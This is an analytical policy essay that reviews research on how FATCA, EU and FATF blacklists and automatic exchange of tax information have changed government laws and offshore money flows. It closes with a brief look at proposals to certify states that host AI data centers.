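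Suppose a bank outside the United States has 50 American clients and receives 20 million dollars a year in American interest and dividends for itself and all its other clients. If it refuses to report the 50, it stands to lose 6 million dollars a year. The threat is strong because it affects income unrelated to the hidden accounts. EU defensive measures, by contrast, usually tax only payments to the listed jurisdiction.

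The threat applied to banks everywhere, whether or not their governments agreed, and the United States did not first have to review a bank's home country or find it non-cooperative. Banks could not easily avoid the tax by routing money through another bank, because compliant banks had to make sure the tax was withheld from American payments they passed on to non-compliant ones.

Many banks, however, risked breaking their own countries' secrecy or data protection laws if they sent clients' names to Washington. If they obeyed those laws, they would lose 30 percent of their American income. Only their governments could resolve this conflict, so the banks had a strong reason to ask them for help.

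In February 2012 France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom announced they would work with the United States on a solution. This led to two kinds of intergovernmental agreement. Under the more common kind, banks report to their own tax authority, which passes the data on to the United States. Under the other, the government allows its banks to report directly to the American tax authority. In return, the United States treats the country's banks as compliant as long as they follow the agreed rules. More than 100 jurisdictions now have such an arrangement.

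The threat also worked without an agreement. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States broke off talks with it. At the end of June, days before the withholding began, Russia passed a law that let its banks report directly to the American authorities.

FATCA therefore changed governments' behavior by first making trouble for their banks. The OECD also modeled much of the Common Reporting Standard on the more common type of FATCA agreement. But some banks avoided the trouble by closing the accounts of Americans living abroad, including people who had hidden nothing.

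FATCA is also narrower than the EU list. It got the United States data on its own taxpayers, but it did not require other countries to change their taxes or share information with anyone else. To copy it, a government must control something that intermediaries need as much as banks need American payments, such as advanced chips for data centers. The EU's measures against a royalty paid to an affiliate in Anguilla give it no comparable leverage over that affiliate, which can do without the royalty if the group moves the trademark.

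## Whether review and listing changed laws and markets

The EU put 17 jurisdictions on its first blacklist in 2017 and lists eight today. It claims that its listing requirements ended more than 120 harmful tax regimes around the world. These numbers do not show how many governments would have made the same reforms without pressure from the EU.

Suppose the EU reviews ten jurisdictions, and eight of them abolish a harmful regime within two years. If seven in ten of the jurisdictions it did not review did the same, the EU's review caused only about one of the eight reforms. Something like this is quite possible, because the OECD, the World Bank, the IMF and the American government were pressing for better tax rules in the same years.

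Comparing all reviewed jurisdictions with all unreviewed ones does not show whether review caused reforms, because the EU deliberately picked jurisdictions it thought risky. Those jurisdictions had more to reform and probably faced more pressure from others too.

A government can also get off a list without fixing what put it there. Panama and Vietnam left the EU blacklist before the Global Forum had raised either country's rating. By 2017 only Trinidad and Tobago remained on the OECD's list of tax havens, according to *Effective Tax Blacklists* (Laffitte and Montagner, 2025), a report for the EU Tax Observatory, a research group. Yet two years later the economists Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that multinationals were shifting up to 40 percent of their profits to tax havens.

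### Just inside and just outside the cutoff

To find out what the EU changed, a researcher needs to compare jurisdictions that are alike except that the EU reviewed only some of them. Matthew Collin, then an economist at the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, used the way the EU chose whom to review to find such jurisdictions in *Does the threat of being blacklisted change behavior?* (2020).

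In September 2016 the European Commission published a scoreboard of 160 countries and territories outside the EU. It ranked them on three things:

- **Economic ties with the EU**, such as trade and investment.
- **Financial activity**, such as flows of dividends, interest and royalties.
- **Stability**, meaning control of corruption and the quality of regulation. Stability counted against a jurisdiction, because people who hide money prefer to keep it somewhere safe.

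The Commission turned each rank into a percentage, so a jurisdiction that ranked 8th out of 130 scored about 6. The Commission then selected jurisdictions that scored below 60 on ties, below 40 on financial activity and below 70 on stability. It exempted the poorest countries and a few, such as Switzerland, that already had transparency agreements with the EU. This left 81, although the EU eventually screened 92.

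One way to test whether EU review leads to reform is to compare jurisdictions just inside the cutoff for review with those just outside it, a method economists call regression discontinuity. For example, two island states might both meet the cutoffs for ties and financial activity, but one scores 69 on stability and the other 71. They are nearly the same, yet the EU reviews only the one with 69. If jurisdictions just inside the cutoff later reform more, the review is the most likely reason.

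Collin plotted how well each jurisdiction was doing by early 2020 against its distance from the cutoff, fitted a line on each side, and measured the gap between the two lines at the cutoff. He did not match jurisdictions in pairs. Because there were three cutoffs, he combined the scores into one distance. A jurisdiction that scores 50, 50 and 80 misses two cutoffs by 10 points each, so he placed it 20 points away. He repeated the test using only the stability cutoff, since most jurisdictions near it had already met the other two.

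Crossing the combined cutoff made a jurisdiction 60 to 75 percentage points more likely to be on one of the EU's lists in December 2017. Most of this increase came from the grey list, and the effect on blacklisting was too small to distinguish from zero. Collin therefore tested the effect of EU review and threats much more than the effect of blacklisting.

### Little change in the laws overall

Collin used the EU's own three categories for its demands, which are transparency, fair taxation and measures against profit shifting, and also looked at some individual steps. The table shows whether jurisdictions the EU selected did better.

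| Outcome by early 2020 | Combined cutoff | Stability cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for transparency | No clear change | No clear change |
| Global Forum rating of at least Largely Compliant | Clear improvement | No clear change |
| Reviewed, with no harmful tax regime left | Clear improvement | Clear improvement |
| Average score for measures against profit shifting | No clear change | No clear change |
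| Membership of the Global Forum | No clear change | No clear change |
| Membership of the OECD's forum on profit shifting | Clear improvement | Clear improvement |

The large apparent improvement in harmful regimes partly reflects how Collin had to measure it. Nobody has a complete record of harmful regimes, because officials find them only where they look. Collin counted a jurisdiction as a success if the EU or the OECD had reviewed it and no harmful regime remained. A jurisdiction that nobody had reviewed counted as a failure, even if it had never had such a regime. Because selection by the EU led to a review, some of the improvement was automatic.

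Collin analyzed each step separately and found that selection clearly raised the chance of a review, by more than 60 percentage points. It had a much less certain effect on whether reviewers found a harmful regime and the government then abolished or changed it. The EU probably reduced the number of harmful regimes, but these data cannot confirm its figure of 120.

The effect of selection on Global Forum ratings is also uncertain. At the combined cutoff, selection raised the chance of a passing rating by as much as 90 percentage points. At the stability cutoff, the estimates were between 14 and 31 points, and Collin could not rule out an effect of zero. Both results may be right, since the two tests cover somewhat different jurisdictions, but the evidence that selection led to a reform is weaker when only one test shows the effect.

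Other outcomes may have improved modestly without the tests detecting it, because each test rests on only 40 to 80 jurisdictions near the cutoff. For example, Collin scored each government on the share of three steps against profit shifting that it had taken. If the EU's review had persuaded the typical government to take one more step, the average score would have risen by 0.33, but his test could reliably detect only increases of about 0.5 or more.

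The jurisdictions near the cutoff were also poorer than the places people usually think of as tax havens, with a median income of about $4,200 per person. A rich financial center with many European clients has more to lose, and the EU may press it harder in private. Collin's method cannot measure how such centers responded.

He also studied a period when the list carried few penalties. The EU had restricted its own development funds, but nobody knew how much of that money had gone through the blacklisted jurisdictions, and the coordinated tax measures were not due to start until 2021. Some member states also penalized places that the EU had not listed. The Netherlands had 15 jurisdictions on its own blacklist in addition to the EU's. If some of those reformed because of the Dutch list, the jurisdictions that the EU had ignored would have improved too, and the EU's review would look less effective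 than it was.

### More members for the OECD's forum

The strongest result concerns the Inclusive Framework, the OECD's forum on profit shifting. Governments that join promise to adopt four minimum standards, which require them to remove harmful tax practices, prevent abuse of tax treaties, settle treaty disputes and exchange large multinationals' country-by-country reports. Members also take part in negotiating new international tax rules.

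In January 2017, as the EU's review began, jurisdictions just inside the cutoff were no more likely to be members than those just outside it. By that summer, they were much more likely to be members. The EU did not publish its list until December, so these jurisdictions joined while the EU was still questioning them and they could anticipate being listed.

Collin estimated the effect on all the reviewed jurisdictions by comparing growth in Framework membership among them with growth among the rest. Membership rose by about 30 percentage points more in the reviewed group. Of the 137 members in April 2020, 74 had been through the EU's review, and in a rough calculation he attributed about 17 of these to the EU. By that estimate, the Framework was roughly 15 percent larger than the 120 members it would otherwise have had.

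The figure of 17 is cautious because Collin treated the 30 percentage points as a 30 percent increase. A rise of 30 points across the 81 selected jurisdictions would mean about 24 extra members. But the Framework first met officially in June 2016, so he had only a few months of data to check whether the two groups had been joining at the same pace before the EU stepped in. He describes the result as indicative.

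Joining a forum is much easier than changing a tax system, and a small government may join mainly to satisfy Brussels. But the OECD reviews its members' tax regimes, and by then it had dealt with about 1.3 harmful regimes per member. If the 17 newcomers were typical, the EU's pressure led to the reform or abolition of about 22 more, mostly through the OECD's work.

The EU's pressure did not work for every kind of membership. Reviewed jurisdictions were no more likely than others to belong to the Global Forum or to have signed the multilateral tax treaty. Yet IFC Review's *Three years after the EU blacklist arrived, what has changed?* points out that the EU often told governments to do both. Many jurisdictions had probably joined before the EU asked, which would leave fewer for it to bring in.

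### Four years on, the money had not clearly moved

*The Impact of Tax Blacklisting* (Collin 2023), a World Bank paper, revisited the question with more data and found only limited improvements in tax governance four years after the list began. According to Laffitte and Montagner's summary, jurisdictions had done more to limit unfair tax practices and were much more likely to have joined the Inclusive Framework, as in the earlier study.

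He also found no clear effect of the reforms on offshore wealth or shifted profits, which are what the EU ultimately cares about. Laffitte and Montagner add that he found none on foreign investment either. His main explanation is that the EU never targeted most of the jurisdictions that host this money.

According to Laffitte and Montagner, multinationals report only about 1 percent of their foreign profits in the jurisdictions on the EU blacklist, so even a very effective blacklist of this size would barely change the worldwide total. If every listed jurisdiction closed its harmful regimes and all the profits there went home, about 99 percent of multinationals' foreign profits would stay where they are, though many of those profits come from real business.

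Laffitte and Montagner found something similar in France, which has had its own blacklist since 2010. About 15 percent of the French firms they studied had ownership links to a blacklisted jurisdiction, while about 60 percent had links to at least one place on a broad list of tax havens. The share with links to blacklisted jurisdictions fell over time, but only because France removed jurisdictions from its list. When they kept the list constant, they found no decline.

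So a listing can change a government's laws without much effect on the companies that use its territory. This fits the weak penalties described earlier, which often leave a company with much of its tax saving. A stricter penalty can change what companies do. In 2015 Ecuador introduced a surtax on companies whose ultimate owners were in blacklisted jurisdictions. Laffitte and Montagner cite research that found almost all the affected companies switched to owners outside those jurisdictions. The change went beyond ownership, since the companies also reported higher profits and owed more tax.

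Ecuador collected more tax, which was presumably its aim, but this does not show that the jurisdictions on its list changed their laws. A company can avoid the surtax by leaving a listed jurisdiction, whatever the government there does.

Depositors, as opposed to companies, have reacted more clearly to automatic exchange of information than to the EU list. One likely reason is that a tax office cannot learn from a listing who owns a particular account.

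### What investors thought of the first list

Even if tax data show little effect, share prices might show that investors took the list seriously. Aija Rusina, an economist at the Norwegian School of Economics, examined how investors reacted when the EU published its first blacklist on 5 December 2017. She studied 13,149 publicly traded companies with foreign subsidiaries, of which 2,031 had at least one subsidiary in a blacklisted jurisdiction.

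Share prices move for many reasons, so Rusina used a method called an event study. She used a year of earlier data to work out how closely each company's shares followed the market, then compared their actual performance with that pattern over five trading days, from the day before the list came out until three days after it. If the market rose by 1 percent and a share that normally keeps pace with it fell by half a percent, the "abnormal" loss is 1.5 percentage points.

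Companies with subsidiaries in blacklisted jurisdictions did 0.56 percent worse than the others. For a company worth 10 billion dollars, that is a loss of 56 million dollars. The exposed companies' abnormal losses totaled about 56 billion dollars. Laffitte and Montagner compare this with a loss of at least 112 billion dollars after the announcement of the global minimum tax, a much broader reform.

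There are some good reasons to think that the list caused share prices to fall. The fall was largest for companies in places that investors had not expected to be listed, and prices recovered somewhat when the EU later removed jurisdictions from the list. Retailers lost more than other companies, perhaps because shoppers can boycott them. Companies that avoided more tax than their peers also lost more.

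But the size of the loss is uncertain. The exposed companies were much larger than the rest and had more foreign subsidiaries. When Rusina compared them with companies from the same country with a similar number of foreign subsidiaries, the gap shrank to 0.34 percent. Two other methods, which account for all the companies facing the news on the same day, gave estimates of around 1 percent.

A bigger problem is that about 40 percent of the subsidiaries in blacklisted jurisdictions were in South Korea, and another 19 percent were in the United Arab Emirates. South Korea is a large industrial economy, where a foreign company's subsidiary is more likely to sell cars or make electronics than to hold a trademark for tax reasons. Any other news that week about companies with Korean business could have distorted the result, and few companies with a shell in Palau contributed to it.

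The study also measures only what investors expected. They may have feared audits, boycotts or penalties that never came. The losses fell on the companies' shareholders, so a blacklisted government would come under pressure only if the companies responded by leaving. Collin found no sign that they did in early data on foreign investment and offshore deposits.

### Can reputation do the work on its own?

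Rusina's result is interesting partly because the 2017 list carried almost no penalties. In the month before it came out, Luxembourg and Malta told the other EU finance ministers that sanctions were unnecessary because a listing would scare investors away by itself. Their argument is a serious one, even though both countries do a great deal of offshore business and had an obvious interest in mild rules.

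The political scientist Jason Sharman made it in 2009. Offshore centers compete for clients partly by looking respectable, so an international body can hurt them just by declaring them tax havens. Laffitte and Montagner distinguish two ways in which Sharman thought governments respond:

- **Before they lose business.** The Cayman Islands and Mauritius depend heavily on large institutional investors such as pension funds, which worry about their own reputations. Both reacted to the OECD and FATF lists of the 2000s before the lists had cost them much.
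- **After they lose business.** Saint Kitts and Nevis depended more on individual clients, who care less about appearances. It took corrective action in 2000, after both bodies had blacklisted it.

If Sharman is right, a blacklist may have worked even if it had no visible effect on money flows, because the governments with most to lose would reform first and their investors would have no reason to leave. The Swiss survey by Arel-Bundock and colleagues offers some support, since a warning about the country's reputation moved respondents about as much as a warning about sanctions.

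Almost any pattern in deposits fits the argument that stigma works, because a fall after listing can be credited to stigma, and the absence of a fall to early reform. Whether laws change is a better test. Collin points out that early reforms by threatened governments would have appeared in his study as an effect of the EU's review, and he found little apart from the Inclusive Framework. This is a good reply for jurisdictions near his cutoff, but it doesn't settle the question for the Cayman Islands or Mauritius, the kind of places Sharman was writing about.

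A bad reputation may attract some clients. *The impact of blacklists on external deposits*, a study of several blacklists, found that being listed often had no effect on the growth of bank deposits, sometimes reduced it, and sometimes increased it, which researchers call the "stigma paradox". People who want to hide money may use a blacklist to find places to hide it. So reputation probably matters most where clients have their own reputations to protect.

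### The FATF grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) seems to get stronger results with its lists on money laundering and terrorist financing. Its blacklist covers high-risk countries that are not cooperating, and its grey list covers countries that have serious weaknesses but have agreed to fix them. The FATF updates both lists three times a year. Grey-listing does not by itself restrict any transaction.

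The political scientist Julia Morse argues that banks and investors penalize listed countries. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), she describes how they use a credible list to identify risky countries and may then restrict lending and investment there, which gives the government a reason to change its laws. According to Collin, she found that grey-listed countries were significantly more likely to make money laundering a crime, although her title suggests that she mainly studied laws against financing terrorism. In either case, she measured whether governments passed laws, which is easier than enforcing them.

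In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) examined 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list. They estimate that inflows of bank payments and capital fell by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP in the quarters around a listing. For a country with a quarterly GDP of 10 billion dollars, that is 130 to 260 million dollars less coming in.

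A country's finances may deteriorate for the same reasons that the FATF lists it, or because American interest rates have risen. Lagarda and Verastegui accounted for these other causes in two ways. They used machine learning to choose, from a long list of economic conditions, the ones that best predicted the flows and the listings, and controlled for them. They also compared each country with itself immediately before and after the FATF published its decision, and found that inflows dropped by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points of GDP. Countries and investors can often see a listing coming, but they do not control its exact date, so a sudden drop at publication is good evidence that the listing itself reduces inflows.

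After grey-listing, bank inflows fell by 2.1 percent of quarterly GDP in emerging and developing economies and by 0.9 percent in advanced ones. Countries that left the list recovered only 40 to 70 percent of what they had lost.

The headline numbers overstate how secure these results are. The fall in bank payments was not statistically significant when the analysis accounted for few economic conditions, and it became clear only as Lagarda and Verastegui added more. Letting an algorithm choose the conditions reduces the risk that researchers pick the ones that give the answer they want, but the result still depends on adjusting for them. The evidence on foreign exchange was also much weaker than that on bank payments and capital.

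Other researchers disagree about whether the effect exists. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, say their results cast doubt on the idea that markets enforce the FATF's standards. An earlier study of 38 tax havens by Robert Kudrle also found no consistent effect of the OECD and FATF lists on banking. Lagarda and Verastegui reply that many earlier studies used yearly data, which can easily hide a sharp fall in one quarter, and missed the money that left while the FATF was still deciding. This plausibly explains some of the disagreement. But they also note that estimates for FATF blacklisting change with the choice of countries and the definition of a listing, so relying on any single number would be unwise.

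### Why banks react to one list more than the other

Suppose a small exporter in a country newly grey-listed by the FATF is waiting for a $50,000 payment from abroad. The customer's bank sends the money through a correspondent, a large international bank that handles payments for smaller ones. The correspondent's software assigns each country a risk level, and the FATF's announcement raises the level for this one. The payment is then held until an employee checks who is sending it and why. If this happens often enough, the correspondent may decide that serving the exporter's bank is not worth the effort.

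The correspondent bank is protecting itself against fines and extra work, whether or not anyone there disapproves of the country or wants it to reform. A grey-listing can therefore delay the exporter's money even though the exporter has nothing to do with money laundering. Most of the EU's tax measures, by contrast, raise the tax on certain payments and don't affect anyone else.

The pattern of losses fits this account. Inflows fell more consistently than outflows rose, and they fell most in countries that trade a lot or are open to foreign capital. Lagarda and Verastegui also cite a study of interbank messages, which found that grey-listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments, with no consistent change in the number they sent. Another study they cite found that these countries lost correspondent banks.

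The FATF also gives governments only about three months at a time to make progress, while the EU has often set deadlines a year away. Katrin Eggenberger, whose work Laffitte and Montagner summarize, argues that an FATF blacklisting carries more sanctions and does more harm to a country's reputation than an OECD listing did. Any of these differences could help explain why governments take the FATF more seriously, even if Case-Ruchala and Nance are right about the banks.

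It is hard to say how much stronger the FATF's effect is, because Morse measured new criminal laws, while Collin measured a range of tax reforms, many of them harder to carry out. If Collin had looked only at whether governments joined the Inclusive Framework, the EU would have seemed very effective too. The clearest difference is in money flows, where Lagarda and Verastegui found a sizable fall and Collin found no clear response.

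A fall in inflows does not show that pressure from banks causes reform. To show that, researchers would have to establish that governments whose countries lose more money, or have more to lose, reform sooner because of it. Lagarda and Verastegui did not test this. They also measured only money sent through formal channels, and they warn that some of the missing money may have arrived through money-transfer businesses or digital currencies instead. If so, the country lost less than they measured, but some of its payments moved to places where officials are less likely to notice money laundering.

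Relying on banks also means that the harm from a listing can outlast it. The FATF can take a country off the grey list once it is satisfied with the reforms, but it cannot order a correspondent bank to return, and a small country may not offer enough business to justify the time and money needed to rebuild the relationship. An exporter there could therefore still be waiting for its payments after its government has done everything the FATF asked.

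## Whether hidden money was reported or moved

Collin found no clear effect of the EU list on offshore wealth, but bank deposits and tax records show effects of the information-exchange rules that the list helps enforce.

Suppose the jurisdiction where the dentist banks joins automatic exchange, passes the right law and makes its banks report every account the law covers. Her tax office will still learn about her million euros only if she keeps the money there, in a form the rule covers and in an account that someone must report. If she changes any of these, the jurisdiction can comply fully and send nothing about her. Ratings of its laws cannot show how often this happens, so researchers have to examine data on the money itself.

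### Moving to the next haven

Tax havens signed more than 300 information agreements between April 2009 and the end of that year to meet the G20's test of twelve each. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) tests whether the agreements brought money home. It uses confidential data from the Bank for International Settlements on how much the residents of each country kept in each of 13 havens between late 2003 and mid-2011. The paper could therefore compare, for example, French deposits in Switzerland before and after the two countries signed an agreement, using pairs of countries without one as a benchmark.

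On average, an agreement reduced deposits by about 11 percent. Some deposits belonged to companies that the agreements did not affect. If tax evaders owned about half of the deposits, as Johannesen and Zucman assume, the evaders' deposits fell by roughly 22 percent. Most of the money stayed where it was, perhaps because tax offices rarely asked about it. Between 2006 and 2010 the United States made only 894 requests under its more than 80 treaties, although a single Swiss bank admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

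The money that moved seems to have gone mostly to other havens. Total deposits in havens stayed at around 2.7 trillion dollars from 2007 to 2011, but their distribution changed. Guernsey signed 19 OECD-standard agreements with non-haven countries and its deposits fell by 15 percent, while Cyprus signed two and its deposits grew by 60 percent. These are only two cases, but the full data show the same pattern. Each additional agreement that a country such as France signed raised French deposits by about 1.2 percent in havens that still had no agreement with France, but did not raise them in havens that already had one.

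After France and Switzerland agreed to exchange bank information, someone secretly recorded one of France's richest people talking with her wealth manager about two undeclared Swiss accounts worth $160 million. He suggested moving the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had promised France any information. The recordings became public, and the money eventually went back to France.

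The data cover only bank deposits, while about three-quarters of foreigners' wealth in Switzerland was in shares and bonds. But the agreements applied to shares and bonds too, so their owners had the same reason to move them. Johannesen and Zucman concluded that signing havens up one at a time rewarded the least cooperative ones, and that a single agreement covering all havens at once would work better.

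### Automatic exchange and the American exception

The Common Reporting Standard came close to such an agreement. More than 100 jurisdictions joined, including all the large havens, but the United States did not.

*Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020) found that the new standard reduced deposits in havens by 11.5 percent. A summary from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), *Cross-border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* (2021), puts the fall at about 45 billion dollars and reports that foreign deposits in the United States rose by about 55 billion.

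In the working paper behind the article, Casi, Spengel and Stage (2018) used a method similar to Johannesen and Zucman's. They compared deposits in havens with deposits in other countries, before and after each haven passed its reporting law, between late 2014 and autumn 2017. Excluding EU members, which an earlier EU savings directive had already affected, the fall in haven deposits was 27.9 percent. Casi, Spengel and Stage also compared the United States with other non-haven countries, and found that deposits in the United States rose by 10.9 percent more once the standard took effect.

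The data do not track individual depositors, so nobody can tell how much of the money in the United States came from havens. The American gain was larger than the havens' loss, so some of the money probably came from elsewhere. But the rise began when banks in most other places started collecting data for foreign tax offices, which is good evidence that some depositors were looking for secrecy.

Offshore wealth stayed at around 7 percent of the world's household financial wealth from 2001 to 2023, according to estimates that Godar and Vergara cite in *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency*, while business moved from Switzerland toward Asian centers, the United Kingdom and the United States. Because the total includes both declared and hidden wealth, only tax records can show whether transparency has failed or whether many people kept their foreign accounts and began to pay tax on them.

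### What Danish taxpayers did

Denmark's tax authority gave the economists Boas, Johannesen and colleagues its records on the whole population, including about 650,000 reports a year on Danes' foreign accounts. *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (2026), which first circulated in 2024, matches those reports with tax returns and international bank transfers.

They estimate that without automatic exchange, Danes would have had about 30 billion kroner (nearly 5 billion dollars) of hidden wealth in foreign accounts in their own names in 2019. The table shows what happened to this money.

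| What happened to the hidden wealth | Billion kroner | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Owners brought it back to Denmark | 13.2 | 44% |
| Owners left it abroad but began to declare it | 6.0 | 20% |
| Owners did not declare it, but the tax office can now find it | 3.6 | 12% |
| It remains out of reach | 7.3 | 24% |

The first two rows and the part of the third that auditors corrected add up to 67 percent. Boas and colleagues therefore estimate that automatic exchange closed about 70 percent of the gap, with a plausible range of 56 to 95 percent.

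The strongest evidence is on money brought home. Boas and colleagues compared transfers to Denmark from recipients' own accounts in havens with transfers from other people's accounts there, such as a foreign employer's. The two grew in parallel until 2012. Then governments announced automatic exchange, and by the end of the decade transfers from people's own accounts had risen by about 150 percent relative to the others. Nearly all the increase came from the richest 1 percent. Recipients' recorded wealth in Denmark rose by the amount transferred, while their declared foreign wealth did not fall, so they had almost certainly been hiding the money.

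The number of people declaring foreign income also rose, from about 15,000 in 2015 to almost 50,000 in 2020. Most of the newcomers had small accounts.

To find out what remained undeclared, the tax authority audited 543 taxpayers, most of them chosen at random, whose foreign banks had reported noticeably more interest and dividends than the taxpayers had declared. Boas and colleagues estimate that 78 percent of all taxpayers with such discrepancies had declared too little, but the figure was only about 45 percent among the 100 people with the largest discrepancies. Many of the other discrepancies came from mistakes, such as a bank reporting the wrong amount or currency, or a taxpayer entering the income in the wrong box, so the tax office cannot simply bill everyone with a discrepancy.

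Some accounts never appeared in a report. Boas and colleagues identified 20,383 people who had moved money to or from their own foreign accounts in both 2019 and 2020. Banks should have reported all of them, but the Danish tax office could match only 48 percent to a report. Part of the gap arose in Denmark, because the office could match only 68 percent of all the reports it received to a named person. If banks had reported everyone, the office should have found about 68 percent of this group. It found 20 percentage points fewer, which implies that banks sent no report on about 30 percent of these people (20 out of 68), who owned about 17 percent of the group's foreign wealth. The banks may have broken the rules or been exempt from reporting these people.

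These results are much better than the deposit data alone suggest. The two are compatible, partly because Danes began bringing money home in 2013, before the period that Casi and colleagues studied. But Denmark has a well-funded tax office and relatively little offshore wealth, so 70 percent is probably too high for many other countries.

### Accounts the bank did not have to report

The most detailed view of the rules from inside a bank comes from records that a hacker stole from Cayman National Bank's branch on the Isle of Man, a self-governing island between Britain and Ireland. The records, which a transparency group published in 2019, covered about 4,500 customers and included the reports that the bank had prepared for foreign tax authorities. Bomare and Collin (2025), in *When Bankers Become Informants*, compared these reports with the accounts to see whose money the reports left out.

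They found that the standard's design excused the bank from reviewing and reporting 81 percent of the wealth that residents of participating countries owned there in 2018. This is because the standard also treats "investment entities" as financial institutions, and when one of them has a bank account, the bank can leave the reporting to the entity or its manager. A trust company or asset manager is an investment entity if it earns at least half its income from managing or investing financial assets for clients. A company that such a manager runs is also one if its own income comes mainly from investments.

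Suppose the dentist puts her million euros into a company that a trust company on the island manages for her, and her company opens an account at the bank. The bank may well know she is the owner, because it has to check for money laundering. But the trust company now has to report her, and it depends on her for its fees. If she and a few associates control the entity that has to report, she is practically reporting herself.

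Bomare and Collin could not tell how much of that 81 percent was reported, because they had no access to the investment entities' reports. Foreign tax authorities would hear about roughly 90 percent of the wealth at the bank if the entities reported everything, and about 10 percent if they reported nothing. The true share could be almost anywhere in between, and the island's government would struggle to determine it. In 2021 it had 11 banks to supervise, but more than 9,000 financial institutions reporting under the standard.

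The bank was responsible for the other 19 percent. Bomare and Collin estimate that it reported half of this and that the rules excused it from reporting another 32 percent, mainly for two reasons:

- The standard is lenient toward "active" companies, which get most of their income from business instead of interest, dividends or rent. A bank reports an active company to the jurisdiction where it is incorporated, without naming its owners. If a British consultant sets up an active company on the Isle of Man and banks there, the company is local and the bank reports nothing. The bank decides which companies are active, partly from what they tell it, so an investment company has a reason to pose as an active one.
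- A bank can ignore a company account that existed before the standard took effect, as long as the balance at the end of each year is no more than 250,000 dollars.

Bomare and Collin could not explain why the remaining 18 percent was missing. The bank may have made mistakes, it may have known something about these clients that was not in the leak, or the researchers may have read an ambiguous rule differently from the bank. Almost none of the missing reporting involved people with accounts in their own names. The bank reported 89 percent of what it should have for them in 2016 and 98 percent in 2018.

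Some clients closed their accounts before the bank could report them. Companies whose owners lived in countries joining an exchange agreement were about 10 percent more likely than others to close their accounts within three months of the announcement. Individuals waited longer, and were about 3 percent more likely to close theirs shortly before the reporting period began. The leak does not show where the clients' money went. Some may have taken it home and declared it, as many Danes did.

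This evidence comes from one small bank, and Bomare and Collin left out clients that were trusts because British tax changes had affected many of them. Other banks may have far fewer investment entities among their clients. But tax havens in general have more financial institutions than their income levels would predict, so the problem is unlikely to be confined to one island.

Boas and colleagues are more optimistic about wealth held through companies. Such wealth made up 46 percent of the household wealth that foreign institutions reported to Denmark, so holding wealth through a company does not guarantee secrecy. Danes also brought home much more money from accounts in one haven whose registered owners were in another, which is typical of shell companies. But the test for missing reports covered only accounts in people's own names, and the evidence on company audits started from accounts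 the tax authority already knew about, so both would have had trouble detecting the gaps that Bomare and Collin found. Automatic exchange seems to work well for accounts in people's own names, and much less reliably for people who can pay for a company and an adviser.

### When the tax office has the data

A report on a foreign account brings in no tax unless someone uses it. In *Does automatic information exchange work in developing countries?*, Johannesen, Riedel and Larsen (2026) studied this problem in South Africa, whose households own 80 to 85 billion dollars abroad, about 20 percent of GDP. They matched reports on more than a million foreign accounts with tax returns and audits.

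When automatic exchange began, the foreign financial income that South Africans declared doubled from about $200 million to $400 million a year. But foreign banks were reporting about $800 million, so taxpayers were still leaving out about half, even though the tax office had the figures.

People who failed to declare foreign income took only a small risk. About 10 percent of comparable taxpayers had their returns corrected after an audit, and not declaring foreign income raised that by only about 1 percentage point. The tax office apparently did not compare the reports with the returns systematically. The risk was much higher for people with large foreign incomes, and they responded. The number declaring more than 100,000 dollars nearly tripled between 2015 and 2017, while the number declaring less barely changed.

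This is encouraging for countries with few auditors, because a tax office can still bring in a good deal of money by concentrating on the largest accounts. Boas and colleagues also cite a 2026 study of Colombia that found large improvements. The OECD's *Global Forum's tax transparency capacity building programme reaches new heights in 2025* (2026) reports that developing countries have identified 48 billion euros in extra revenue since 2009 through the transparency standards, but the members counted this themselves and included more than automatic exchange. *Bridging the Gap Between Tax Transparency and Revenue Outcomes* (2026), from the African tax authorities' association ATAF, says that many developing countries still struggle to turn the information into revenue.

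Most poorer countries do not receive the data. Johannesen and colleagues report that only about a third of middle-income countries take part in automatic exchange, and no low-income country does. South Africa's results show what these countries might gain if they could join.

### Three routes of escape

People have three main ways to keep money hidden from automatic exchange, and each has a counterpart for compute. None requires the jurisdiction under review to break the standard, so even a strict peer review could miss them.

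The dentist can move her money to another place. After 2009 she could choose among havens without an agreement, and now the United States is the most important place outside the standard. She could also buy citizenship or residence in another country, as some people do, so that her bank treats her as living there and its reports go to the wrong tax office or to none. Getting more jurisdictions to join the standard would help stop her from moving the money, but not from misleading the bank about where she lives.

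She can also buy an asset that the standard doesn't cover, such as real estate, unlisted shares or precious metals. The standard covers bank deposits, listed shares, bonds and many other financial products. If she withdraws her million euros and buys an apartment in London, the bank has nothing left to report, although she still owes tax at home on the rent. Bomare and Collin cite research that found real estate investment from havens increased after those havens joined automatic exchange. They also cite a study that found property prices rose in markets open to foreign buyers after FATCA took effect. That evidence is less direct, since prices rise for many reasons. Governments can close this route by extending the rules to more assets, as they are now doing with crypto-assets.

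Finally, she can leave the money in the same bank and use an exemption in the rule by putting it in an active company or an investment entity. Bomare and Collin suggest making banks report every account, including those of investment entities. The banks should already have most of the information from their money-laundering checks, and governments would have far fewer institutions to supervise. The Isle of Man would closely watch 11 banks instead of relying on thousands of small firms to report their own clients.

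## What a review of a data-center host state would examine

Tax reviewers check whether the relevant records exist and whether the jurisdiction can obtain them and shares them. A review of a state that hosts AI data centers could check the same things, although no international body does so yet. Researchers have proposed judging states by how well they oversee AI, and some of their proposals cover chips.

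### Proposals to certify states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions instead of companies. Its assessors would examine whether a state's laws included agreed minimum standards and whether its regulators could enforce them. National regulators would still deal with the companies. This should reassure governments that fear foreign inspectors might learn the secrets of their leading AI developers.

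The model comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each state oversees its airlines, but the power to ground planes belongs to governments. The United States, for example, can bar a country's airlines if the country falls short of the organization's standards. The Global Forum and the EU divide the work in much the same way.

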